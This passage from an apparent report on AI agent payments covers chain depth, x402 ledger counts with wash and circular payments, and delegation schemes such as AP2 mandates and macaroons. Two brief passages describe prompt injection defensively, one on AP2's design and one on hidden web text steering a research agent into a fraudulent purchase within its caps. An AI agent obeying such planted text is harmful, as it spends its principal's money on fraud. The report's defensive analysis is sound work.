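Developers often cap the depth as well. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects. In 21 of them (30%), agents could not start subagents at all, and only nine (12.9%) were built for several levels. Some that seemed to allow unlimited nesting had explicit limits in their code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), subagents in Claude Code can nest three layers deep. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) also has a default limit of three, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes how Codex switches off its delegation tools at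 the maximum depth to prevent endless recursion. These caps apply within one company's software. A chain between firms has no common owner to set a cap, so costs have to limit its length.

### What limits depth

Every seller keeps part of what it receives. If each spent a quarter of its income on its next supplier, the payments in a chain would fall from $2.00 to $0.50, $0.125, $0.031, $0.008 and $0.002. The seventh payment would be smaller than Coinbase's $0.001 settlement fee. With a card fee of 30 cents plus 2.9%, the chain would end after two payments. Sellers that mostly resell other people's work could pass on 80% of their income, which would allow 35 payments before the $0.001 fee exceeded the price. Settlement fees are therefore unlikely to limit the length of a chain of resellers.

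Delays add up because each buyer waits for its supplier, which may be waiting for its own supplier. In Diagon, the median task took 0.6 minutes and the slowest took 15. Three median tasks, each waiting on the next, would take almost two minutes, longer than the 65-second payment authorisation in the x402 specification's example.

Information also gets lost when agents summarise each other's work. He models a task as N separate findings that pass up through k tiers of agents, where one tier means a single agent working alone. The number that reaches the final answer is

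Y = Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N¹⁻ᵟ

Here C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, μ is the chance that a subagent's instructions lead to the work its parent wanted, and δ measures how much an agent overlooks when its memory is crowded. He estimated C at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34. The last term is the same no matter how the agents divide the work, so each extra tier multiplies the result by Cμ, or about 0.54. Two tiers deliver 54% of what a single agent would, three deliver 29% and four deliver 15%.

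These estimates probably exaggerate the loss, because He measured C by whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, which counts rightly ignored results as lost. Extra tiers also keep errors out of the main agent's memory, and they save money on large tasks because a single agent's bill rises faster than the number of findings. Weighing lost findings against errors in memory, He puts the best number of tiers at two or three for the sessions in his data, with only about one more for a task 100 times larger. Handovers can also distort what the person wanted, even when they preserve the facts.

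Checking may limit the length of chains the most, because it does not get easier as the work gets cheaper. Diagon's posters could recognise excellent work, and disputed only 5% of jobs that scored 90% or more. They disputed 41–65% of middling jobs, which scored between 30% and 70%, and among jobs that scored below half, their payments had little to do with quality. In a longer chain, every buyer has to judge the work it receives before building on it.

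Undetected failures compound along a chain. In a variant of the model by Kikuchi and colleagues, some inputs are defective, so a firm has to buy 1 + τ units to deliver one good one. With a τ of 10%, the tenth firm's work reaches the final customer at about 2.4 times its original cost. Firms in the model respond by doing more of the work themselves, which shortens the chain. Chains should therefore grow longest where a program can easily test the result, as with code that must pass a fixed set of tests. It is much harder to test whether an installer's reviews are genuine, so the research service has more reason to check them itself.

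## How much do agents buy today, and for whom?

Analysts can count x402 payments because each one is recorded on a public ledger. The best-known count comes from a Chainalysis report published on 14 October 2026. According to *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026), Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025.

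Grigera Naón reported that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the report, lists model inference as the largest category, followed by data and search. Agents also bought financial information and security audits of blockchain software. Most of the audits came from one automated service, AgentLISA.

The small payments make up most of the transactions but little of the money. By June 2026, payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. FintecDaily suggests that agents had begun to pay for heavier services, such as processors rented by the hour and datasets bought in bulk. That is possible, but the size of a payment doesn't show whether it rented a processor or moved money between two wallets with the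 same owner.

Chainalysis also found that the median gap between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón interprets these figures as showing that developers are paying for continuing work rather than trying the protocol once.

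Other counts give different totals:

| Source | Ledgers and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FintecDaily | Base, Solana and others, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period, looser rule | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
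| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without known wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

The ledger has no "x402" label, so each analyst has to decide which transfers to count as x402 payments. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million on Base by late June. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted another 11.6 million there in the 30 days to 3 August. Together, these exceed Chainalysis's total for the end of September, so Chainalysis must have left out some payments that the others include.

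### Following the money through linked wallets

A payment can be real in the sense that coins moved and still involve no customer. Ling and colleagues tried to find out how much of the x402 total came from buyers who were independent of the sellers. Their method has five steps:

1. **Find the payments.** The signed authorisation in an x402 payment leaves a standard mark in the USDC records, but other products leave the same mark. Counting every marked transfer on Base gives $772 million. Ling and colleagues kept only marked transfers that a known x402 facilitator had submitted, which reduced the total to $44.1 million.
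2. **Identify the payer.** The facilitator submits the transfer, so the ledger lists one of its addresses as the sender. The payer is the wallet that signed the authorisation, and the mark includes that wallet's address.
3. **Group the wallets.** Ling and colleagues looked up who had funded the wallets that pay each large seller. If the money came from one funder that deals with almost nobody else, they put the funder, the paying wallets and the seller in one linked group. They also grouped batches of addresses with the same improbable ending. Exchanges did not count as funders, because they send money to thousands of unrelated customers.
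4. **Follow the seller's receipts.** They then traced where the seller sent its income. In value closure, money paid for services circulates inside one linked group and reaches nobody outside it. A company may well fund a hundred agent wallets from one account, but an ordinary sale gives the seller no reason to send its receipts back to that account.
5. **Sort each payment.** A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if the linked group is completely closed. It is internal if payer and seller belong to one group that lets some money out. Everything else is unattributed.

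| Result | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Four completely closed groups made up most of the rest. (Economic theory has closed loops of its own, in which machines produce only for other machines, but a wallet that pays itself produces nothing.)

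The largest internal group belongs to a payment service called lnpay. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main wallet. The main wallet received $415,765 in total and sent $408,848 back to the funder, so the same dollars circulated many times. The remaining $6,917 is about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. Because it left the group, Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious.

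They do not accuse lnpay of faking anything. A company that manages wallets for its customers might record real purchases in this way, just as a card processor moves money between its own accounts. But they argue that such transfers can't be counted as 31.6 million purchases by independent buyers. Some of the groupings could also be wrong. If every group based only on shared funding were a set of independent buyers, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%.

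By their figures, independent demand is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all the internal and unattributed money. The lower one includes only unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar. Most unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue, which could be private services or ordinary wallets. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the method may have missed connections between payers and listed sellers.

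The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base direct payments to only 811 addresses, and two of those addresses account for 77% of the listings. Of these addresses, 624 have received a payment and 249 have earned at least $10. Among those that have received a payment, the median address has earned $3.96 in total.

Fake or circular payments cost very little to make, and public league tables rank services by number of payments. Until the end of 2025, the main facilitator charged nothing and covered the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators could reproduce the whole count of 136.7 million for about $356,000 in network fees. When the main facilitator began charging per settlement on 1 January 2026, the daily count fell by about 684,000. Several large groups also wound down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

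The data platform behind Dune's *Agentic payments* still classifies each of these payments as business-to-business commerce, with "high" confidence, because of the protocol it came through.

### Why regular timing no longer reveals a fake

Investigators of fake trading on crypto exchanges traditionally looked for robotic behaviour. They took identical amounts, round numbers, steady intervals, round-the-clock activity and a shared source of funds as signs that one person was running many accounts.

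The research service in the heat-pump example would show nearly all of these signs. It sends 60 payments of exactly one cent, moments apart, from a wallet that its company fills. If the company ran 200 such wallets, they would all have the same funder. Yet the data sellers earn the money, and a real person wants the report. Ling and colleagues rely mainly on where the value ends up because this test still works when honest buyers are programs.

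Wallets that vanish after one day are also a poor sign of fictitious or internal payments on x402, though analysts often suspect them. Only about 2% of the payers in such payments were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

This makes Chainalysis's wallet figures weaker evidence of growing demand. Repeat deposits could come from a developer with a working agent or from an operator recirculating the same money. A short gap between deposit and first payment is just as ambiguous. In one of the largest linked groups, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day, presumably because a script had started them together. That group's activity predates Chainalysis's latest figures, so it cannot explain them directly.

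Payment timing still helps distinguish catalogue customers from internal and fictitious payers. Ling and colleagues scored how strongly each payer's activity bunched into certain hours of the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate day and night. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median score was 0.79 for those buying from catalogue services outside any linked group, 0.12 for internal payers and 0.08 for fictitious ones. A randomly chosen catalogue customer would score higher than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time.

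A daily rhythm in purchases suggests that people's working hours drive them, though a scheduled job could also produce one. The absence of a rhythm is weaker evidence that no person is behind the purchases, because an agent that monitors prices all night for a real client would also show almost no rhythm.

Ling and colleagues tried once to judge the unattributed payers by behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent or manufactured, and models trained on the clear cases flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. Honest agents behave in much the same way, so both the people and the models may have been recognising automation rather than manufactured payers. Ling and colleagues therefore keep this estimate out of their main results.

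### How much of the rest comes from agents?

Independent demand doesn't have to come from AI. An ordinary script that checks a price every hour can pay through x402 without using an AI model. In his study for the analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge tried to separate demand from AI agents from demand from ordinary scripts.

He began with $52.7 million in payments and removed, in turn, payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.6 million of likely commerce. These screens are less precise than tracing each wallet's funds, and they would exclude a new seller with nine real customers.

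Hodge then applied two tests to the remaining payers:

| Test | What a payer must do | Share that looks agentic | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Pay through a facilitator, average less than $1 per payment, and pay varying amounts | 7.5% | $1.9 million |
| Strict | Meet the permissive test, keep up the pattern for months, and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller | 0.6% | $154,000 |

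Requiring payments to vary in amount considerably reduces the number of payers that pass. Hodge assumes that an agent explores different services and products, whereas a script repeatedly pays one service the same price. He admits that this may undercount agents, because many of today's agents could have a single purpose and a single supplier.

The heat-pump example shows how large that bias could be. The checking agent buys every model run from one provider and counts as a script if the price is always $0.08. The woman's assistant fails because its $2.00 payment exceeds the allowed average. Only the research service passes the permissive test, because it buys both one-cent queries and a fifty-cent check.

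The tests can also mistake a simple script for an agent, since a script would pay varying amounts if its supplier charged by length or current demand. They are a rough guide to how much activity resembles that of an exploring, multi-purpose agent. By that measure the market is tiny. Hodge estimates the agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, about what the strict test implies when averaged over the whole period.

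He also found that the goods changed sharply over time. In late 2025, much of the identifiable commerce on Base was speculation, largely consistent with people minting meme tokens. Ling and colleagues trace the October 2025 surge to one such token, PING, which buyers could mint by paying through x402. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned mid-year. Chainalysis's list of inference, data and audits therefore covers only some of x402's uses.

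Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) shows the same problem in one month's data. The data company counted every payment with the signed-authorisation mark on five blockchains in August, whether or not a known x402 facilitator submitted it. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the $2.6 billion. Bitquery treated very small payments as the agents' share and found that two repeating loops made up 83% of them.

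In one loop, on Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent circulated among a few hundred paying and a few dozen receiving addresses. In the other, on Base, one wallet paid one address about three times a second for 52 days. It made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, so varying amounts do not guarantee a busy market. About 2.2 million small payments a month remained after excluding the two loops. Bitquery notes that a ledger does not record whether an AI is behind a wallet.

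### Registered agents and active ones

Counting agents instead of payments has similar problems. Jin and colleagues studied EIP-8004, a public registry where anyone can record an agent's identity on a blockchain and others can leave feedback about it. On 3 August 2026 the registry held 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains.

Registration was a poor guide to use. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. Only 20,922 identities, or about one in 18, advertised a service through MCP. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to these identities on three blockchains, and 445 had sent at least one successful transaction in the first seven months of 2026. Many of the transactions they could classify were token transfers or trades on exchanges rather than purchases of services.

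In the same study, Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers on x402 in 30 days. Payments totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. There were about 23 registered identities per buying wallet, although buyers did not have to register. Jin and colleagues interpret the figures as an active market with a broad range of sellers, but they did not group wallets by owner, and a few very busy wallets could account for much of the average of 689 payments per buyer. The wallet in Bitquery's Base loop would make about 7.6 million payments in 30 days at its usual rate.

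Bitquery also checked whether sellers lasted. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment on Base in July, fewer than 6% received one in August. Nearly all of those that dropped out had received fewer than ten payments. Of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading. The median seller in August took in $2.50. There seem to be a small group of regular sellers and a much larger number of experiments.

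### Purchases on company accounts

The audits cover only what agents buy on public ledgers. A company that runs agents usually already has accounts with its model provider and cloud supplier, so it has little reason to pay them one cent at a time in cryptocurrency. Most agent purchases may therefore appear on ordinary monthly bills.

Suppose the checking agent's operator has an account with the inference provider. The agent sends the same draft, the provider runs the same model, and the $0.08 appears on an invoice with thousands of other charges. The request chain is the same, but its fourth step no longer appears on the ledger. If all the companies in the example worked this way, the woman's report would add nothing to the x402 count. MPP sessions have a similar but smaller effect because they bundle many purchases.

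It is also hard to tell whether a person or an agent chose to buy a server or database. A coding agent that builds a website may create a database using its developer's login. The cloud company charges the developer, and the bill looks the same whether the developer or the agent decided that the site needed a database. The company could separate the two using its logs, which record the software that made each request, but outsiders cannot check the resulting figures the way Ling and colleagues checked a public ledger.

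Calls from one model to another are even harder to identify. A model provider receives text and bills the customer's account, whether the text is a question someone typed, an instruction from an agent halfway through a task, or a request from a subagent. In a coding session like those He analysed, one instruction from a person can set off many model calls, all charged to that person's account or their employer's. These calls are machine requests, and some are purchases, but a count of wallets would not include them.

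Purchases that agents make for people, which Visa calls macro commerce, mostly don't appear on the ledgers either, because they suit existing card networks. There is little sign that they were common by the end of 2025. AI tools accounted for less than 1% of traffic to retail and travel merchants during the 2025 holiday season, according to Flagship Advisory Partners, although this traffic had grown more than tenfold in 15 months.

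Even that figure counts visits, not purchases by agents. It can include a person who clicks a link in a chatbot's answer and then pays by hand. The automated share of web traffic is also a poor measure of purchases, because a program may read hundreds of pages and buy nothing, or compare 50 shops and make one purchase. API traffic is a closer measure when the seller charges for each call, but there may be one step or six between the call and the person who wanted the result.

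The ledger figures therefore overstate independent demand and understate agents' total purchases. The $154,000 from Hodge's strict test covers one payment method under one definition of an agent, so it would be a poor estimate of the whole market.

### How far from a person do the requests start?

These data show that programs make a great many payments, but not that most requests already start several steps from a person. If a person asks an agent for a report and the agent buys 60 data queries, 60 of the 61 requests come from a program, but none is more than two steps from the person.

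Ling and colleagues looked for signs of longer chains. They mapped the payments on Base as a network and found a collection of stars, each with a large receiving wallet at the centre and many payers around it. Sellers shared few customers. Almost no wallets belonged to the network's strongly connected core, where money can get from any wallet to any other. They take this to mean that value does not pass through intermediaries.

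That evidence rules out less than it seems to. A strongly connected core requires a route back to the start, but in the heat-pump chain money goes from the assistant to the research service, then to the checking agent and the inference provider, and never returns. A market full of such chains could have an empty core. A seller might also receive money in one wallet and pay suppliers from another, or pay them by card. Even when a single wallet receives and sends payments, the ledger doesn't record whether the incoming payment was the reason for the outgoing one.

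The limited evidence suggests that chains are short. In He's coding sessions, no subagent started another, so the work stayed within two steps of the user. The daily rhythm of purchases from catalogue services also suggests that many of them follow human activity fairly closely. Both findings concern small parts of the market, and neither covers chains between companies that pay each other by invoice.

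The number of steps between a person and a payment is only one measure of how removed the person is. The wallet on Base makes three payments a second through the night without anyone approving them, yet it may be only one step from the person who switched it on. The ledger would look the same whether that person checks its results every morning or forgot about it in July.

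## Can a purchase be traced back to the person who authorised it?

A payment on a public ledger identifies a wallet, but not the person or company that controls it. To connect its $0.08 sale to the woman who asked for the report, the inference provider in the heat-pump example would need a separate record of what she allowed and how that permission reached the checking agent.

Digital signatures make such records possible. A signer signs with a private key that nobody else should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the text since. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to record what people allow their agents to buy. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups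 to lock down AI agent payments* dates the donation announcement to 28 April 2026.

### What the person signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds of these signed records, or mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be closed, naming one finished purchase, or open, setting conditions for a later one.

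If the woman is present when her assistant buys the report, the seller first signs an offer of one report for $2.00. The assistant drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a program with no AI model in it, such as a wallet app on her phone. The app shows her the purchase and signs the mandates after she confirms with a fingerprint.

If she expects to be away, her assistant restates its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it and signs open mandates in advance. The open mandates include the assistant's public key, so another program could not use copies of them. When the assistant finds a suitable offer, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open mandates.

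| | Present at the purchase | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | One purchase at its final price | Conditions for a later purchase |
| Who signs the final purchase | The trusted surface, after she confirms | Her assistant, with its own key |
| What the seller checks | The signature and the match with its own offer | The same, and every condition on the goods |
| In the example | "This report from this seller for $2.00" | "One report on installers, up to $5.00, today" |

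The conditions can limit the amount, the total budget, the payees, the payment method, the dates and how often the agent may buy again. They can also list acceptable items and sellers. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a person approves one style of gold trainers in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200. The mandates expire after an hour, and the agent buys the trainers for $199. A seller's software has to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. The seller can then ask the person to come back and approve the purchase herself.

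AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an AI model into following an attacker's instructions. They treat every agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do all the checking. A tricked assistant might still choose a bad report, but it could not spend $6.00 on one.

The signature may not be the woman's own. In one arrangement, an organisation such as her bank issues her a credential, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company that provides her assistant signs with its own key after its app has asked her whether she agrees. The seller then relies on the company's assurance that she agreed. If a fault made the app skip the question, the mandate would look the same.

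AP2 also cannot represent some very small purchases, because it counts dollar payments in whole cents. A one-cent data query fits, but the $0.0011 word-counting call from the Agentic AI Foundation's test does not. The documentation defines the limit on an amount in cents, but one example sets the maximum at 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 100.

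AP2's most important gap for request chains is that it covers only one agent. According to the specification, AP2 could in principle let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another, but this is "outside the scope of the current specification". AP2 can therefore connect the woman to the $2.00 report, but not to the check or the model run.

### Records that grow and permissions that shrink

Older systems already pass permissions between programs. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another, for example to read a calendar. The program receives a token, a digital pass that describes what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, extended this by letting a program exchange a token it has received for a new one at an authorisation server, which issues tokens.

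The new token can name the person as its subject and the program now acting for her as its "actor". If that program passes the job on, the next token names the new actor and nests the earlier one inside its entry. In the heat-pump chain, the record would grow like this:

| Token shown to | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research service | The woman | Her assistant | None |
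| Checking agent | The woman | Research service | Her assistant |
| Inference provider | The woman | Checking agent | Research service, her assistant |

The inference provider could read the whole route from this token. However, under RFC 8693, recipients must base their decision only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The list of actors doesn't limit what a new token allows, because the authorisation server decides that. The inference provider also has to trust the server that wrote the list. That is easy inside one company, but the heat-pump chain would need a server that all the companies trust, or several servers that trust each other.

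Macaroons work the other way round. They limit what a holder can do without naming anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Macaroons* as an improvement on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor. The issuer has a secret key K and gives each macaroon an identifier. It then computes a tag with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

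t₀ = H(K, identifier)

To add a limit c₁, such as "at most $2.00", the holder computes t₁ = H(t₀, c₁) and passes on t₁ without t₀. The next holder can add a limit c₂ by computing t₂ = H(t₁, c₂). Each macaroon carries its identifier, its list of limits and only the latest tag. Anyone with t₂ can add a third limit, but to remove c₂ they would need t₁, which they cannot compute from t₂. The issuer checks a macaroon by starting from K, repeating every step and comparing the result with the tag.

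Only someone who knows K can do this check, and anyone who knows K can also make new macaroons. That is fine for a company protecting its own service, but a bank would not give its secret key to every inference provider. Biscuit, a later open-source format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of limits, and each holder can add another block without contacting the issuer, signing it with a one-time key that came with the token. Anyone with the issuer's public key can then check all the blocks.

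### Passing the heat-pump mandate down the chain

A chain that leads back to the woman needs both the names in an actor record and the increasingly tight limits of a macaroon. To combine them, each party would sign a grant that names the next party's public key and adds further limits. The chain should show whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate, which is how *Agent-to-Agent Finance* frames the question.

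| Who signs | Who may use the grant | Cap | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Her assistant | $5.00 | One report on local installers, and what it takes to produce it, by 6 p.m. |
| Her assistant | Research service | $2.00 | This report |
| Research service | Checking agent | $0.50 | One check of this draft |
| Checking agent | Nobody further | $0.08 | One model run, for this request only |

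The checking agent would send all four grants to the inference provider with its request. The provider's software would then:

1. Check the woman's signature against a list of banks or other issuers that the provider trusts.
2. Check that the key named in each grant signed the next one.
3. Compare the purchase with every limit in all four grants. The price of $0.08 has to be no more than the smallest cap, and the time has to be before 6 p.m.
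4. Confirm that the last grant belongs to this request, and that nobody has already used it or cancelled an earlier one.

A party can narrow the permission but not widen it. If the research service wrote $10.00 in its grant, the assistant's $2.00 cap would still apply. In general, the chain allows only the purchases that every grant allows, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the set of purchases that grant i allows.

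This rule works when the chain is a single line, but not when it branches. The research service could sign a $0.50 grant to each of ten checking agents. Together the grants would allow $5.00 of spending under a $2.00 permission, yet each seller would find its own chain valid. Somebody has to keep a running total. AP2 requires one when a mandate has a budget for repeated purchases, but in a branching chain all the sellers would have to report to the same place.

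Limits on goods are harder to pass on than limits on money. Under AP2's rules, the final purchase must meet every condition in the chain. If the woman's mandate allowed only one item, a report, and only one payee, the research service, the provider would have to reject the $0.08 model run because it is a different product from a different seller. The woman's grant in the table therefore also covers what is needed to produce the report. Software can compare $0.08 with $5.00, but it cannot so easily tell whether a model run helped to produce a report on installers. A person or another AI model would have to judge that.

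Once the assistant has paid the research company $2.00, the money belongs to the company, which doesn't need the woman's permission to spend $0.50 of it. Her grant is then evidence of what the later purchases were for, but it doesn't authorise them. If the research service drew directly on her account instead, the limits would protect her own money during those purchases too.

Evidence of purpose is easier to misuse than authority to spend. The research service could leave her grant off the request and still buy the check. It could also attach her grant to a draft it was writing for somebody else. The signatures would match, because the research service decides which draft to send.

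### Identifying the agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general system in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in existing sign-in systems. The second identifies the agent and describes its abilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do for this user and for how long. A service that receives these tokens can check who gave which agent permission to do what.

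A service cannot enforce an instruction like "don't spend much on this", so South and colleagues also propose translating ordinary language into structured rules that software can apply and auditors can inspect. The woman's instruction might become a $5.00 cap, a list of permitted kinds of seller and an expiry time. If an AI model does the translation, she still has to check that the rules match what she meant. AP2 carries the same risk of mistranslation, because the assistant drafts the mandate before she signs it.

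AP2 deliberately leaves out the agent's identity because its designers want limits that hold even if nobody trusts the agent. Sellers can decide separately whether to deal only with agents they know. Much of the payment industry's work in 2026 concerned that decision, under the name "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make when they open an account.

The FIDO Alliance has given the work to two groups. One covers how people delegate actions to agents, including how to distinguish actions started by a user from those started by an agent. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The other, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments and is building on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 expresses what a user has authorised and Verifiable Intent proves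 it. Card issuers, networks and merchants could each check that proof without relying on one company's private logs.

Mastercard already registers and authenticates agents before they buy anything on its network, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Registration identifies the agent that is buying, and with Verifiable Intent each transaction also carries proof of what the agent's user allowed.

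EMVCo, which is owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the draft would let companies register a consumer's intent and look it up before, during and after a payment. Unlike an AP2 mandate, which travels with the purchase, an EMVCo record would stay in one place and the payment would refer to it. This makes the record easier to update or cancel. But a seller needs permission to read it, and the draft covers only card payments, so the inference provider in the heat-pump chain would probably have no access.

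EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as coming from one. In September, TechNode reported that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard had begun a shared know-your-agent framework (*Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments*, 2026). By November, Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were piloting know-your-agent controls (Daly, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, 2026).

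This work is at an early stage. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says it is unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

### What a valid chain proves

If all four grants pass the inference provider's checks, the provider knows that someone who controlled the woman's key, or a company that vouches for her, granted limited authority. It also knows that each later party passed on part of that authority, and that the $0.08 purchase fits every limit it could test.

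PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* suggests that a dispute over an agent's purchase may depend on what the consumer told the agent, how long the agent's authority lasted and whether the purchase stayed within the limits. In AP2, the mandates and signed receipts together can provide useful evidence of what each party saw. But AP2 does not yet set rules for keeping or retrieving these records, and a bank that holds only the payment mandate would have to get the checkout mandate from the seller or the agent.

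A valid chain doesn't prove that the woman foresaw or wanted the purchase. She had never heard of the checking agent. According to its documentation, AP2 provides "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", but a signature shows only that she accepted the terms on her screen, and people often accept terms they haven't read.

A purchase can also be fraudulent even if it meets every limit. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation as one of the main open problems in agent payments. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that causes the research service to buy its check from the page's owner, who takes the $0.50 and returns an empty list of errors. Every signature is genuine and the price is within the cap. AP2 limits the damage from such fraud, and here the woman cannot lose more than $5.00.

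The chain may not begin with a person, since a company can hold a signing key and its server can sign a new grant every night. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* accepts both people and institutions as principals, which makes sense if the aim is to find someone accountable, but the human-request criterion requires a person. To show that a person was there, the first signature would have to depend on something like the fingerprint check in AP2, and sellers would have to trust the issuer to have carried out that check.

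The lack of a chain also proves little, because a basic x402 payment carries no mandate, whether it comes from a forgotten script or from an assistant whose user is waiting for the answer. A developer could attach mandates to x402 payments, though, since AP2 includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while its user is away.

### Privacy and bargaining

A complete chain would give the inference provider much more information than it needs. The provider would learn that a particular woman wants a heat pump and which companies are working for her. It would also see the caps of $5.00, $2.00 and $0.50, which come close to revealing every supplier's prices. The research service could use this information more directly, and might charge more than $2.00 for the report if it knew the assistant could spend $5.00.

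AP2 addresses part of this problem by splitting the information. The seller receives the mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive the mandate with the budget. The agent must also reveal only the conditions that matter for the purchase. If the woman approved five possible sellers, the one she buys from need not see the other four. The split fails if the seller processes its own payments, which AP2 allows, because the same company then receives both mandates.

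A zero-knowledge proof could also hide the spending cap by showing only that a price is below it, although AP2's limit on amounts does not work this way. The woman could stay anonymous to sellers if her bank confirmed that one of its customers had signed, used a new key for each mandate so that sellers could not link her purchases, and revealed her name only in a dispute. The inference provider would then rely on the bank's word that there was a person at the start of the chain, which is probably enough for an eight-cent sale.

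### Who registers, and who checks?

Registration is voluntary on open networks, and an entry in a public registry such as EIP-8004 does not prove who owns an agent. An agent built for fraud can stay unregistered or keep registering under new names.

A network with a gatekeeper can solve part of this by refusing agents it doesn't know, as Mastercard can on its own network. Some newer companies combine the two approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, Skyfire links agents' identities and credentials to a directory of services and verifies identity as part of the payment. None of this helps when a seller accepts money from any wallet. A registry that identifies the research service and the company behind it also doesn't identify the woman.

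The inference provider also has little reason to check whether anyone authorised the purchase. An ordinary x402 payment is irreversible, so the provider keeps its $0.08 either way. A modern processor can verify four signatures in about a millisecond, but the provider would also have to maintain a list of trusted issuers, deal with faulty mandates and turn away customers who have no mandate.

AP2 requires sellers to check mandates, but it cannot make a seller use AP2. EMVCo's draft is only for consultation, and nobody has to adopt it either.

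Card networks have more influence because they can decide who pays for fraud. If a merchant runs 3-D Secure, an extra check on online card purchases, the card issuer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment instead of the merchant. A similar rule for mandates would give sellers a reason to ask for them. It would matter most for expensive purchases, such as the deposit for the installer. For eight-cent model runs, a more practical option would be for a payment processor to check mandates for thousands of sellers at once, which AP2 permits. The law could also give sellers a reason to check by making them responsible for purchases that nobody authorised.

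### Grants that fit every purchase

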